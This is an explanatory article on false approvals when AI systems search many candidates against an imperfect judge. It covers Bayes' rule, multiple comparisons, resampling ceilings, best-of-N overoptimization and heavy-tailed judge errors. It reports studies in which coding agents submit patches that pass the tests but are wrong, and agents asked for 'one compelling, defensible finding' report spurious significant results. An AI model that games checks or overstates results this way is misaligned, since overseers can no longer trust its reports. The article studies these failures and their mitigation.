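# False approvals when AI systems search many candidates against a fallible judge

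## What is being searched, who approves, and what counts as a false approval?

In search against a fallible judge, an AI system produces many proposals for one task and passes on only those that an imperfect check approves. The proposals may be programs, proofs, research ideas or trained models. The check may be a set of software tests, a second language model, a human reviewer or a benchmark. Any imperfect check approves some bad work, and checking more proposals creates more chances for this to happen. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called multiple comparisons, since the 1950s, and much of their work applies here.

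A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands, is asked to fix a bug in a large program. It writes many patches (changes to the code), runs a suite of tests on each, and submits one that passes. Each patch is a *candidate*, the agent is the *generator* and the test suite is the *judge*. The number of patches tested is the *search breadth*, N. A candidate is good if it does what the bug report asks without breaking anything else, and bad otherwise, whatever the test results. A *false approval* is a bad patch that passes the tests.

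Research on automatic program repair has long distinguished patches that pass the tests from patches that are correct. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined the patches that two repair systems could produce for 69 real defects. There was no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and at most one for most of the others. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common than correct ones. In the PHP project, which had about ten times as many test cases as the other projects, they were only tens of times more common.

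Language models write far better code than those template-based systems, but the gap between passing the tests and being correct remains. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt 500 real software issues, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An adversarial auditor then wrote new tests to find inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the known correct fix. Patches for only 58.2% of the issues passed these tests too, so by that audit about 31.5% of the approvals were false (the paper gives 26.8%, which is the share of all tasks). The standard may be a little harsh, since a patch can differ from the reference fix in ways the bug report allows. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for all checks of this type.

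### Bayes' rule for approvals

Whoever receives the approved patches wants to know what share of them are good. Statisticians call that share *precision*, and it depends on three rates. The *base rate*, p, is the share of generated candidates that are good. The *true-positive rate*, τ, is the share of good candidates that the judge approves. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of bad candidates that the judge approves.

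Suppose the agent writes 1,000 patches, with p = 5%, τ = 80% and f = 2%. Fifty patches are good, and 40 of them pass. The other 950 are bad, and 19 of those pass. So 40 of the 59 approvals are good, about 68%, and the remaining 32% is the *false-approval share*. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

The false-approval share can be much larger than f. In the example, the judge passes only 2% of bad patches, but a third of its approvals are wrong because bad patches outnumber good ones nineteen to one before testing. The odds that an approved patch is good equal the odds before testing, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. Here that is 1/19 times 40, or slightly better than two to one. With the same tests, precision drops to 17% for a harder bug where only 0.5% of patches are good, and rises to 98% for an easy bug where 50% are good.

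Doctors know this arithmetic from screening for rare diseases, and Colquhoun (2014) applied it to scientific findings in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. *Creating falseness* gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. The usual tests detect 80 of the true ones but also pass 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36% of the positive findings are wrong.

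Real judges can be much weaker than the one in the example. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 619 software issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the official test suites had already classified as correct or incorrect. Tests written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches, the highest rate of any configuration, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Runs without a usable result counted as neither rejections nor acceptances, so f was at most 11.4% and τ/f was at least 4.4, compared with 40 in the example. At a base rate of 5%, as few as 19% of approvals would be good.

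A test suite can reject half of all correct patches, a true-positive rate of 50%, because tests often demand more than the task does. For one bug in a web server, a test written by GPT-5.6-sol required an error message for an empty setting, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct patch. The same test did not check the order of network addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted an incorrect patch. Human-written tests can also demand too much. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) compared benchmark tasks whose tests looked overspecified with tasks whose tests did not. On the suspect tasks, 90% of failing patches failed only the tests for the new behavior and broke nothing that worked before, compared with 51% on the others. One would expect this pattern if many of the rejected patches were correct.

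The formula for precision does not include N. If the three rates stay fixed, a wider search increases the number of false approvals but not their share of all approvals. The next section covers how far this holds when the agent stops at its first success.

### Multiple comparisons

A scientist testing a drug starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the drug does nothing. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the scientist rejects the null and reports an effect. When the null is true, a valid test with a 0.05 threshold rejects it at most 5% of the time. Such a rejection is a type I error, or false discovery. The test's *power* is the chance that it rejects the null when the null is false.

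The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. In 1953, the statistician John Tukey pointed out that 250 independent tests of effects that don't exist will produce 12.5 significant results on average, and that even 18 would be unremarkable (retold in Benjamini and Braun, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*). Reiter, in *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a blog post on evaluating AI, calculates that 100 independent tests have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

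Tukey set out the problem in a monograph that circulated only as mimeographed copies for people who asked. His best-known method compares every pair of groups in an experiment while limiting what statisticians now call the *familywise error rate*, the probability of making even one false claim. Henry Scheffé had a rival method that covered every weighted comparison of the group averages, and the two men argued about it for years. Tukey objected that Scheffé's method gives much wider margins of error to someone who only wants to compare pairs, because it also guards against false claims in comparisons nobody intends to make.

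In the 1990s many researchers still ignored such methods, partly because strict control of the familywise error rate makes real effects hard to detect. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a more lenient target. Suppose a set of tests yields R rejections, V of them false. The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The *false discovery rate* is the average of V/R, counted as zero when nothing is rejected. It never exceeds the familywise rate, and the two are equal when every null hypothesis is true.

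Which measure of error matters depends on how the results will be used. In an example from Benjamini and Hochberg, doctors will adopt one of several new treatments, so wrongly judging even one treatment effective can spoil the decision. A company screening chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate some false leads if they don't overwhelm the follow-up work. An agent that hands its 59 passing patches to human reviewers resembles the drug company. About 19 of those patches, or 32%, are expected to be false approvals. If the patches err independently, at least one false approval is almost certain, so calculating that chance doesn't help the reviewers. The chance that the patch they finally merge is a false approval is a separate measure. It is about 32% if they pick at random, and possibly much lower if they read the code.

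The false discovery rate counts the false-approval share as zero when nothing is approved, so it can be low even when every approval is false. If the agent writes ten patches for a bug it cannot fix, with f still at 2%, the false-approval share is 100% whenever anything is approved. The false discovery rate is only 18%, because nothing passes in the other 82% of such searches. Benjamini and Hochberg chose this definition knowingly, because when every null is true, every rejection is false, and no procedure that ever rejects can push the share below 100%. Colquhoun used the same name for the Bayes' rule quantity in a single experiment, but conceded in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that this might have been a mistake. He also noted there that corrections for multiple testing change nothing when there is only one test, however low the base rate.

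*Selective inference* is a broader problem than running many tests. In *Selective Inference*, Benjamini (2020) defines it as focusing on findings that became interesting only after a look at the data. In a simulated example, 20 estimates each have a 90% confidence interval, and 3 of the intervals miss the true value, close to the 2 expected. But a researcher who reports only the intervals that exclude zero will report four, three of which miss. The intervals are about as reliable as claimed across all 20, but much less reliable among the four reported.

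The remedy is to require validity given the selection. In an ordinary test, a true null yields p ≤ 0.05 at most 5% of the time. A selective test keeps to that limit even among only the cases where the analyst chose to report that null. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, show how much selection can raise the false positive rate. They gave agents simulated data with no effects in it and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Patches are a more extreme case. If the agent submits a bad patch *because* it passed the tests, the probability that it passed is 1, so citing the pass again adds no evidence.

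### From hypothesis tests to approvals

Matching the two vocabularies can be confusing at first, because approving a candidate corresponds to *rejecting* the assumption that it is bad.

| Hypothesis testing | Search against a judge |
|---|---|
| True null hypothesis | Bad candidate |
| Rejecting the null | Approving the candidate |
| Type I error | False approval |
| Significance level | False-positive rate, f |
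| Power | True-positive rate, τ |
| Number of tests | Search breadth, N |
| Share of nulls that are false | Base rate, p |

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) sets up the selection of AI outputs in this way. The p-value is the weak point of the setup, because a raw verdict, unlike a p-value, has no known behavior when the null is true. For example, a language model's score of nine out of ten might be rare or common among bad patches.

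*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) describes the standard way to calibrate a judge's scores using a set of outputs known to be wrong. A new output's value is the number of known-bad outputs that score at least as high, plus one, divided by the size of the set plus one. If 2 of 99 known-bad patches match or beat a new patch, its value is 3/100. This works if the new patch, supposing it is bad, is exchangeable with the known-bad ones, which roughly means they could all have been drawn from the same pool. Even then, the result is not a classical p-value, according to *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, because whether the candidate is bad is itself random and unobserved.

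Without calibration, the rate of false approvals can vary widely. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) treated four agents' verdicts on financial predictors as statistical tests. On data where no predictor worked, the agents reported success in 16–44% of samples, compared with 8% for a conventional test corrected for multiplicity. The samples happened to contain unusually many flukes, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the flukes probably don't explain the differences between agents.

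The comparison is also inexact in a second way, which matters more for what follows. A significance level limits the probability of a false positive for each true null hypothesis separately, over repeated draws of data, whereas a test suite's false-positive rate is an average over many bad patches. A bad patch may pass every time, though most never will.

### Noise and systematic error

*Sampling noise* is the part of a judge's error that can be reduced by averaging repeated judgments. Some software tests pass or fail depending on timing, and a language model can grade the same patch differently on two occasions. Lu and colleagues therefore reran inconsistent results and counted a rejection only when the test failed consistently. *Systematic error* recurs on every run. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) reports a bug for which the relevant tests checked only one type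 of number. A wrong patch that handled that type but threw an error for any other passed the tests, and would pass them again on every rerun.

An f of 2% could mean that each bad patch has an independent 2% chance of passing on each run, or that 2% of bad patches always pass. A single set of verdicts isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but they lead to different results if the agent runs the tests twice and keeps only patches that pass both times. Suppose for simplicity that the same 40 good patches get through. In the first case, the expected number of false approvals falls from 19 to 0.4, and precision rises to 99%. In the second case, the repeat run removes no false approvals, and precision stays at 68%.

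Where the line falls also depends on whether a repeated look means rerunning the same tests or writing new ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the weaknesses of benchmark tests into code that no test exercises and wrong behavior that the tests exercise but accept. Rerunning the same tests fixes neither weakness. Writing new ones may fix both, but Wu and colleagues point out that a newly generated test can share the misreading of the bug report that produced the broken patch. Running more tests can cover more behavior, but it doesn't verify that the expected answers are right.

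### What the system does with the verdicts

The simplest policy is to keep everything the judge approves, as in the example with 59 patches. An agent that needs only one patch can instead draw candidates one at a time and submit the first that passes, which is called *resampling until approval*. If the judge gives scores, the agent can score N candidates and submit the highest, which is called *best-of-N*. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates ranking from verification because a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, while whether a candidate ranks first depends on the others. A top score also doesn't amount to approval, since all the candidates may be bad.

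In *adaptive search*, earlier verdicts influence which candidates come next. Most coding agents work this way, revising a patch after reading a failing test. Adaptive search can exploit noise. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analyzed 240 simulated experiments with no real effect, revising the analysis over ten rounds while able to see the p-value. They declared an effect in 9.6–12.5% of cases, although the intended rate was 5%. When they had to commit to each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

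Search can also exploit a judge's systematic errors, and fresh data does not help with those. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had language models propose claims that the researchers could check exactly against complete tables of results. Tuning the system to score higher with a language-model judge raised its scores but sharply cut the share of true claims for every generator.

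## How do errors grow when candidates are independent and the judge says yes or no?

The simplest search to analyze has independent candidates, constant rates p, τ and f, and a judge that only accepts or rejects. A candidate is both good and approved with probability a = pτ, and both bad and approved with probability b = (1 − p)f, so the judge approves a candidate with probability s = a + b. For the coding agent with p = 5%, τ = 80% and f = 2%, a is 4%, b is 1.9% and s is 5.9%.

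### Keeping every approval

A system that keeps everything the judge approves ends up with Nb = N(1 − p)f false approvals on average, so doubling the number of candidates doubles that average. If f is 1% and all 1,000 candidates are bad, the average is ten. The chance of at least one false approval is 1 − (1 − b)^N. With the same numbers, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

The chance of at least one false approval grows almost in proportion to N at first, then levels off near 1. In the coding example, it passes 50% at the 37th patch. An agent that had to keep this chance below 5% could test only two patches. To test 1,000 patches under the same limit, f would have to be about 0.005%.

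Independence between candidates affects the chance of at least one false approval, but not the average number. Suppose the 1,000 patches are 100 copies each of ten different patches, and the tests always give the same verdict on the same code. The average is still 19, but the chance of at least one false approval drops from near certainty to 17%, because most searches have none and a few have 100 or more. Language models do produce duplicate answers, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) lists them as a possible source of bias in formulas like these, especially at large N.

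The false-approval share is b/s, or 32%, at any search breadth N. The false discovery rate rises with N, from 1.9% for a single patch toward 32% as searches that approve nothing become rare.

### Submitting the first approval

An agent that resamples until approval submits a good patch on attempt j if the tests reject the first j − 1 patches and then approve a good one. This has probability (1 − s)^(j−1) × a. Adding up over at most N attempts gives

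chance of submitting a good candidate = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor on the right is the chance that the judge approves at least one candidate in N attempts. The fraction a/s is the precision from Bayes' rule. More attempts push the right-hand factor toward 1 but don't change a/s, so the chance of success levels off at a/s, which is 68% in the coding example. Replacing a with b gives the chance of submitting a bad candidate, which levels off at b/s. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same limit, along with the average number of attempts needed for an approval, 1/s, which is 17 in this example.

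| N | Average number of false approvals | Chance of at least one | False-approval share | Agent submits a bad patch | Agent submits a good patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 1.9% | 32% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 17% | 32% | 14.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 85% | 32% | 32.1% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 | 19 | over 99.99% | 32% | 32.2% | 67.8% |

The first three measures describe a system that keeps every approved patch, and the last two describe an agent that stops at the first approval. With up to ten attempts, the agent submits nothing 54% of the time. If it had to submit its last rejected patch in those cases, that patch would be bad 99% of the time.

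Iyengar's proof of the formula covers a system that draws all N candidates and then picks at random among the approved ones. (Picking the highest-scoring candidate requires a different formula.) Picking at random is equivalent to stopping at the first approval, because it is the same as putting the candidates in random order and taking the first approved one. Drawing more candidates after the first approval is therefore wasted effort. In simulations on programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping there gave about the same success rate while using 5–25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

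False approvals lower the success rate only slightly when there are few attempts. With ten attempts, the agent succeeds 30.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% if its tests never passed a bad patch. With 100 attempts, the rates are 67.6% and 98.3%. Iyengar proves that the reduction is never more than N times f, so a judge with an f of 0.1% lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point over ten attempts.

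If f were zero, the agent could make up for false rejections with more attempts. When f is positive, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because the agent tries more bad patches for each good one the judge approves. Halving τ to 40% in the coding example lowers the ceiling from 68% to 51%.

How strict a judge should be therefore depends on N. With a single attempt, the success rate is pτ, so a judge can only lower it, by rejecting good work. In Iyengar's data, a language model scored a coding agent's patches. When the agent had one attempt, accepting only patches that scored above 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The paper's planning method, which came close to the best choice in hindsight, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four onward.

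### Why the false share rises when tasks differ in difficulty

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, so the share of wrong submissions grows with the number of attempts. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the judge approves every good answer (τ = 1) and 2% of bad ones. Half of the model's answers are good on 80 of the tasks, and none are good on the other 20.

With one attempt per task, the system submits 40 good answers and 1.2 bad ones on average, so 2.9% of its submissions are wrong. With up to 100 attempts, the 80 easy tasks yield 78.4 good submissions and 1.6 bad ones. But the system now has up to 100 chances to get a bad answer approved on each hopeless task, and it gets one approved on 87% of these tasks. That adds 17.3 bad submissions, so about 19% of all submissions are wrong.

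The false share rises with the same model and judge because the easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, and most of the remaining attempts go to tasks where only a false approval can end the search. A submission that arrives on exactly the tenth attempt is bad 84% of the time. The rise comes from submitting only one answer per task. If the system kept every approval instead, the easy tasks would continue to contribute good answers, and the overall false share would stay at 2.9% for any N.

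In practice, problems differ widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, according to Iyengar. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied data for training models on mathematics and found that approved solutions were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to get one. Human experts rechecked a sample of the approved solutions and judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked solutions found the same trend, but judged only 24% and 13% wrong after five to eight attempts.

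Rao and colleagues also argue that, as N grows, the false share among newly admitted problems approaches 100%. This conclusion depends on a crude estimate of the model's true success rate, which their method sets to exactly zero when a problem yields one approval in N attempts and 1/N is below f. It is safer to say that the share approaches the false share on the hardest tasks. If the 20 hopeless tasks in the example had a base rate of 1% instead of zero, late submissions would be wrong about 66% of the time.

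A small hand check by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, also supports this. They read the reasoning in 105 solutions to grade-school math problems, each with a final number that matched the answer key. The reasoning was sound in all 30 solutions to problems the model usually got right, but faulty in 4 of the 15 solutions to problems where it matched the key at most 10% of the time. Three of those four were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

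Something similar can happen within a single long search if only new discoveries count. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call this the contamination trap in *NOVA*. Suppose that 5% of candidates are good and all of them are new at first, with τ and f as in the coding example. The false share among additions is 32%. Once the system has found the easy ones, perhaps only 0.5% of candidates are both good and new, while bad candidates still get through at the same rate. The false share is then 83%. To keep it steady, f would have to fall in proportion to the supply of new good candidates. The model exaggerates the rise somewhat, because it counts a repeated good find once but a repeated false approval every time. The share would rise more slowly in a system that discarded both kinds of repeat.

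### Weak and strong models under the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on how much resampling can help in 2024. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. The original tests served as the judge and the extended tests as the true standard. They collected at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They collected 1,000 per exercise on HumanEval+ from Command Light, one of the weakest models, because many exercises had no passing solution.

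For each model they calculated a ceiling, the accuracy it would reach with unlimited attempts, which is the average of a/s over the exercises. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some ceilings were below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, so no amount of resampling against those tests could make those models match it. Command Light's ceiling is uncertain because many exercises still had no passing solution after 1,000 attempts.

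Much of the gap came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong. One passing solution sorted a list of number words but dropped duplicates. Wrong solutions that passed were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

Bayes' rule offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern than the paper's suggestion that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks. If a model is right less often, a larger share of its approved answers will be wrong, even if its wrong answers pass no more often than other models' do.

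In Iyengar's reanalysis, wrong answers from weaker models pass less often than those from stronger models. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the false-positive rate f, which is the share of wrong solutions that pass, rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The order was the same on MBPP+ and on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who instead report the share of passing solutions that are wrong.

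Both patterns can hold at once. For example, about 3% of approvals are false for a strong model with a base rate of 90% and an f of 31%, compared with 12% for a weak model with a base rate of 10% and an f of 1.5%. The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, but it makes far fewer of them.

Recalibration can remove the effect for judges that give scores. Iyengar compared Llama-3.1-70B with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B under 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to reset, so anyone who relies on a measured f should measure it again when the generator changes.

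The 2024 experiment covers only short coding exercises, human-written tests and models that are now old. The extended tests may also miss some errors, in which case the real ceilings are lower. *SWE-Proof* showed that newer models still produce many false approvals. The formula also has some direct support on harder problems. Iyengar fitted it to between 8 and 64 samples per problem on CodeContests, with the public tests as the judge, and predicted success for searches of up to 8,192 samples. The prediction error, averaged over these sample sizes, was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a fitted power law.

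### When the tests themselves are faulty

Without a stricter standard than the judge's, a study can't distinguish false approvals from real successes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The paper counted an issue as fixed if any patch passed its tests, so every false approval counted as a success.

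The test suites for 11.3% of the issues gave inconsistent results on the same patch. Some occasionally rejected even the reference fix. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. A patch that didn't sort the output would pass on some runs and fail on others, so an agent that submits enough such patches will get one through by chance. Removing the issues with inconsistent tests left the overall results about the same.

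CodeContests had the opposite fault. For 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used inputs that the problem statement rules out. On such problems τ can be very low, because a solution has to match the quirks of the tests as well as solve the problem. More attempts can compensate only if some correct solutions do pass, and because fewer of them pass, any false approvals make up a larger share of the approved solutions.

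### When to stop

Suppose a good submission has value 1, a bad one has value −c, and submitting nothing has value 0. On a single task with known rates, each attempt has an expected value of a − cb, ignoring the compute it uses. This value is the same for every attempt the agent reaches, so the agent should either continue until something passes or never start. In the coding example a/b is 2.1, so the search is worthwhile if the harm from a bad patch is less than 2.1 times the value of a good one.

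A limit on attempts makes sense when the agent doesn't know how hard the task is, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hopeless tasks, suppose a good submission is worth 1 and a bad one −4. The total value is 35 with a limit of one attempt per task, peaks at 62 with five, and falls to 3 with 100. The best limit is seven attempts if a bad submission is worth −1 and four if it is worth −8.

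Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits in their HumanEval data. They shuffled each model's 200 solutions 1,000 times, submitted the first one to pass within K attempts, and averaged the resulting value for each K up to 200. With c = 4, the best K was at most five for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough c, the best K was zero. The false share rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when c was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

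They also built a simple model with two types of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of exercises were easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. About a quarter of wrong solutions passed the tests. With these numbers, the best K was at most three for values of c between 0.7 and 2. At c = 10, it was zero for almost every model they considered. The best K depends heavily on c, but they offer no evidence about what c is in any real deployment, where a bug in a throwaway script does much less harm than a security hole.

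An agent that could recognize hopeless tasks in advance would do better than one that gives every task the same limit. Bae (2026) simulated this in *Give Up to Get More*, using stored answers and a shared budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. The simulation also used a related model's past results on the same problems. For Pythia-1.4B, a small model that fails most MATH problems, using those results raised the share of problems solved by 11 percentage points compared with giving the problems attempts in turn. The advantage fell to 7 points when f was 2%, and to less than 1 point when f was 5%.

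The advantage disappears because a problem leaves the pool once the judge approves any answer to it. With an f of 5%, false approvals remove most of the hopeless problems anyway, and both methods run out of problems to work on. How much of the advantage is lost depends mostly on the product of f and the average number of attempts. In Bae's calculations for Pythia-1.4B, half of the largest possible advantage is gone when this product reaches about 0.25, for example with 16 attempts and an f of 1.6%.

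Learned judges can fail much sooner on hard problems. Bae set reward models to accept 5% of wrong answers and tested them on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, with an average of two attempts per problem. On difficult science questions, one reward model approved a correct answer for 1.0% of the questions and a wrong answer for 7.8%, so almost nine in ten approvals were false. It accepted only about 5% of correct answers, so τ/f was about 1 and its approvals were no more likely to be right than answers picked at random. On hard MATH problems, a better judge accepted 54% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 36% of its approvals were false.

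## What happens when the system keeps only the highest-scoring candidate?

Many judges, such as reward models, give scores instead of verdicts. A best-of-N system submits only the top-scoring candidate, however large N is, so its performance depends on that candidate's quality. A wider search can make the winning score overstate the candidate's quality by more, and it can also select a worse candidate than a narrower search would have. Ordinary noise in the scores is enough to cause the overstatement, but only some kinds of error lead to a worse choice.

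### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three candidates each have a true value of zero, and the judge's scores have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the winning score overstates the candidate's true value by 0.85 on average. The example comes from the 2006 paper in which James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes it.

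The bias can occur whether or not the scores are normally distributed. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's score is right on average. So the winning score is, on average, at least the best candidate's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's own true value.

The overstatement shrinks when the candidates differ a lot in quality, because the best one then usually wins despite the noise. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the noise, the best candidate wins 73% of the time and the winning score is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the overstatement is only 0.07. For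 repeated samples from one model, the overstatement is probably closer to the larger figure, since many of the samples will be about equally good.

### How fast the overstatement grows

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the largest of N errors averages at most σ√(2 ln N). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a short argument that proves this. Call the largest error Z, and pick any positive number t. The quantity e^(tZ) is one of N such terms, one for each error, so its average is at most the sum of their averages, which is N × e^(t²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality puts e raised to t times the average of Z below the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

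average of Z ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). For N = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ, and the actual average for independent errors is 3.2σ. Increasing N to a million raises that average only to 4.9σ.

In the next example, the candidates also differ in quality. The true values and the errors are both standard normal, and a candidate counts as good if its true value is above 2, so the base rate of good candidates is 2.3%.

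| N | Winning score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Chance the winner is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 16% |

As the number of candidates (N) grows, the winning score becomes less reliable, but the winner improves. With 1,000 candidates, the score is twice the true value, yet the winner is still far better than a candidate chosen at random. A system can reduce the overstatement by adjusting the score or evaluating the winner again, as a later section explains.

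The true value is half the score here because true values and noise have equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables measured from their averages: the expected true value is the score times Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(noise)). If the noise had nine times the variance of the true values, the best of 1,000 would score 10.2 and have an expected true value of 1.0. The expected true value still rises with the score, so when the noise is normal and independent, searching more candidates never makes the chosen one worse on average.

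### Heavy-tailed errors

A candidate can get a very high score by being very good, badly overrated, or some of both. If quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution, a total score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3 than from average quality (0) and an error of 6. So a very high score is good evidence of quality.

If the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential, an extreme score most likely comes from a single huge error. Suppose that large errors become rarer in proportion to 1/x⁴. An error of 6 is then roughly 16 times rarer than an error of 3, whereas a true value of 6 is about 730,000 times rarer than a true value of 3.

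The table below compares two judges whose errors have the same variance, three times that of the true values. One judge's errors are normal, and the other's follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the 1/x⁴ tail.

| N | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
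| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.16 |

The heavy-tailed judge is slightly better than the other when the search covers ten candidates. Its results peak at about 20 candidates, and by 10,000 its choice is barely better than a random pick. Both judges have the same average squared error, so measuring that error would not reveal this.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for a score that is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average over all candidates. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value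 of the candidates that reach the required score grows without bound.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because in the limit the search does as well as picking a candidate at random. It can do worse only if the errors depend on the candidates' quality.

### Errors that depend on the candidate

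The independence assumption treats the judge's error as a random number added to a candidate's true quality, which is hard to defend for the cases that matter most. A flawed safety proposal may score well because it is persuasive, and it may be persuasive because of the same claims that make it wrong. A judge can also be accurate on ordinary candidates but unreliable on strange ones, and a large search finds more strange ones.

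Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice, and they give a counterexample that shows how fragile the good result is without it. The true values are standard normal. The judge scores candidates more than one standard deviation from average without error, and scores the rest with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2. These errors have light tails and are zero on average at every level of quality. Because the judge can overrate only the mediocre candidates, they get the top scores, and the average true value of the selected candidates goes to zero as selection gets stricter. If the judge made the same errors on every candidate, that average would grow without limit, even though such a judge seems strictly worse.

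In the simplest harmful case, the scores have no noise. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is bad and outscores everything else, perhaps because it exploits a bug in the scoring program. Best-of-N picks a bad candidate whenever the search contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. This probability is 0.1% for a single candidate, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000, while the share of candidates with the flaw stays at 0.1%. Scoring each candidate again wouldn't help, because the bug is a systematic error.

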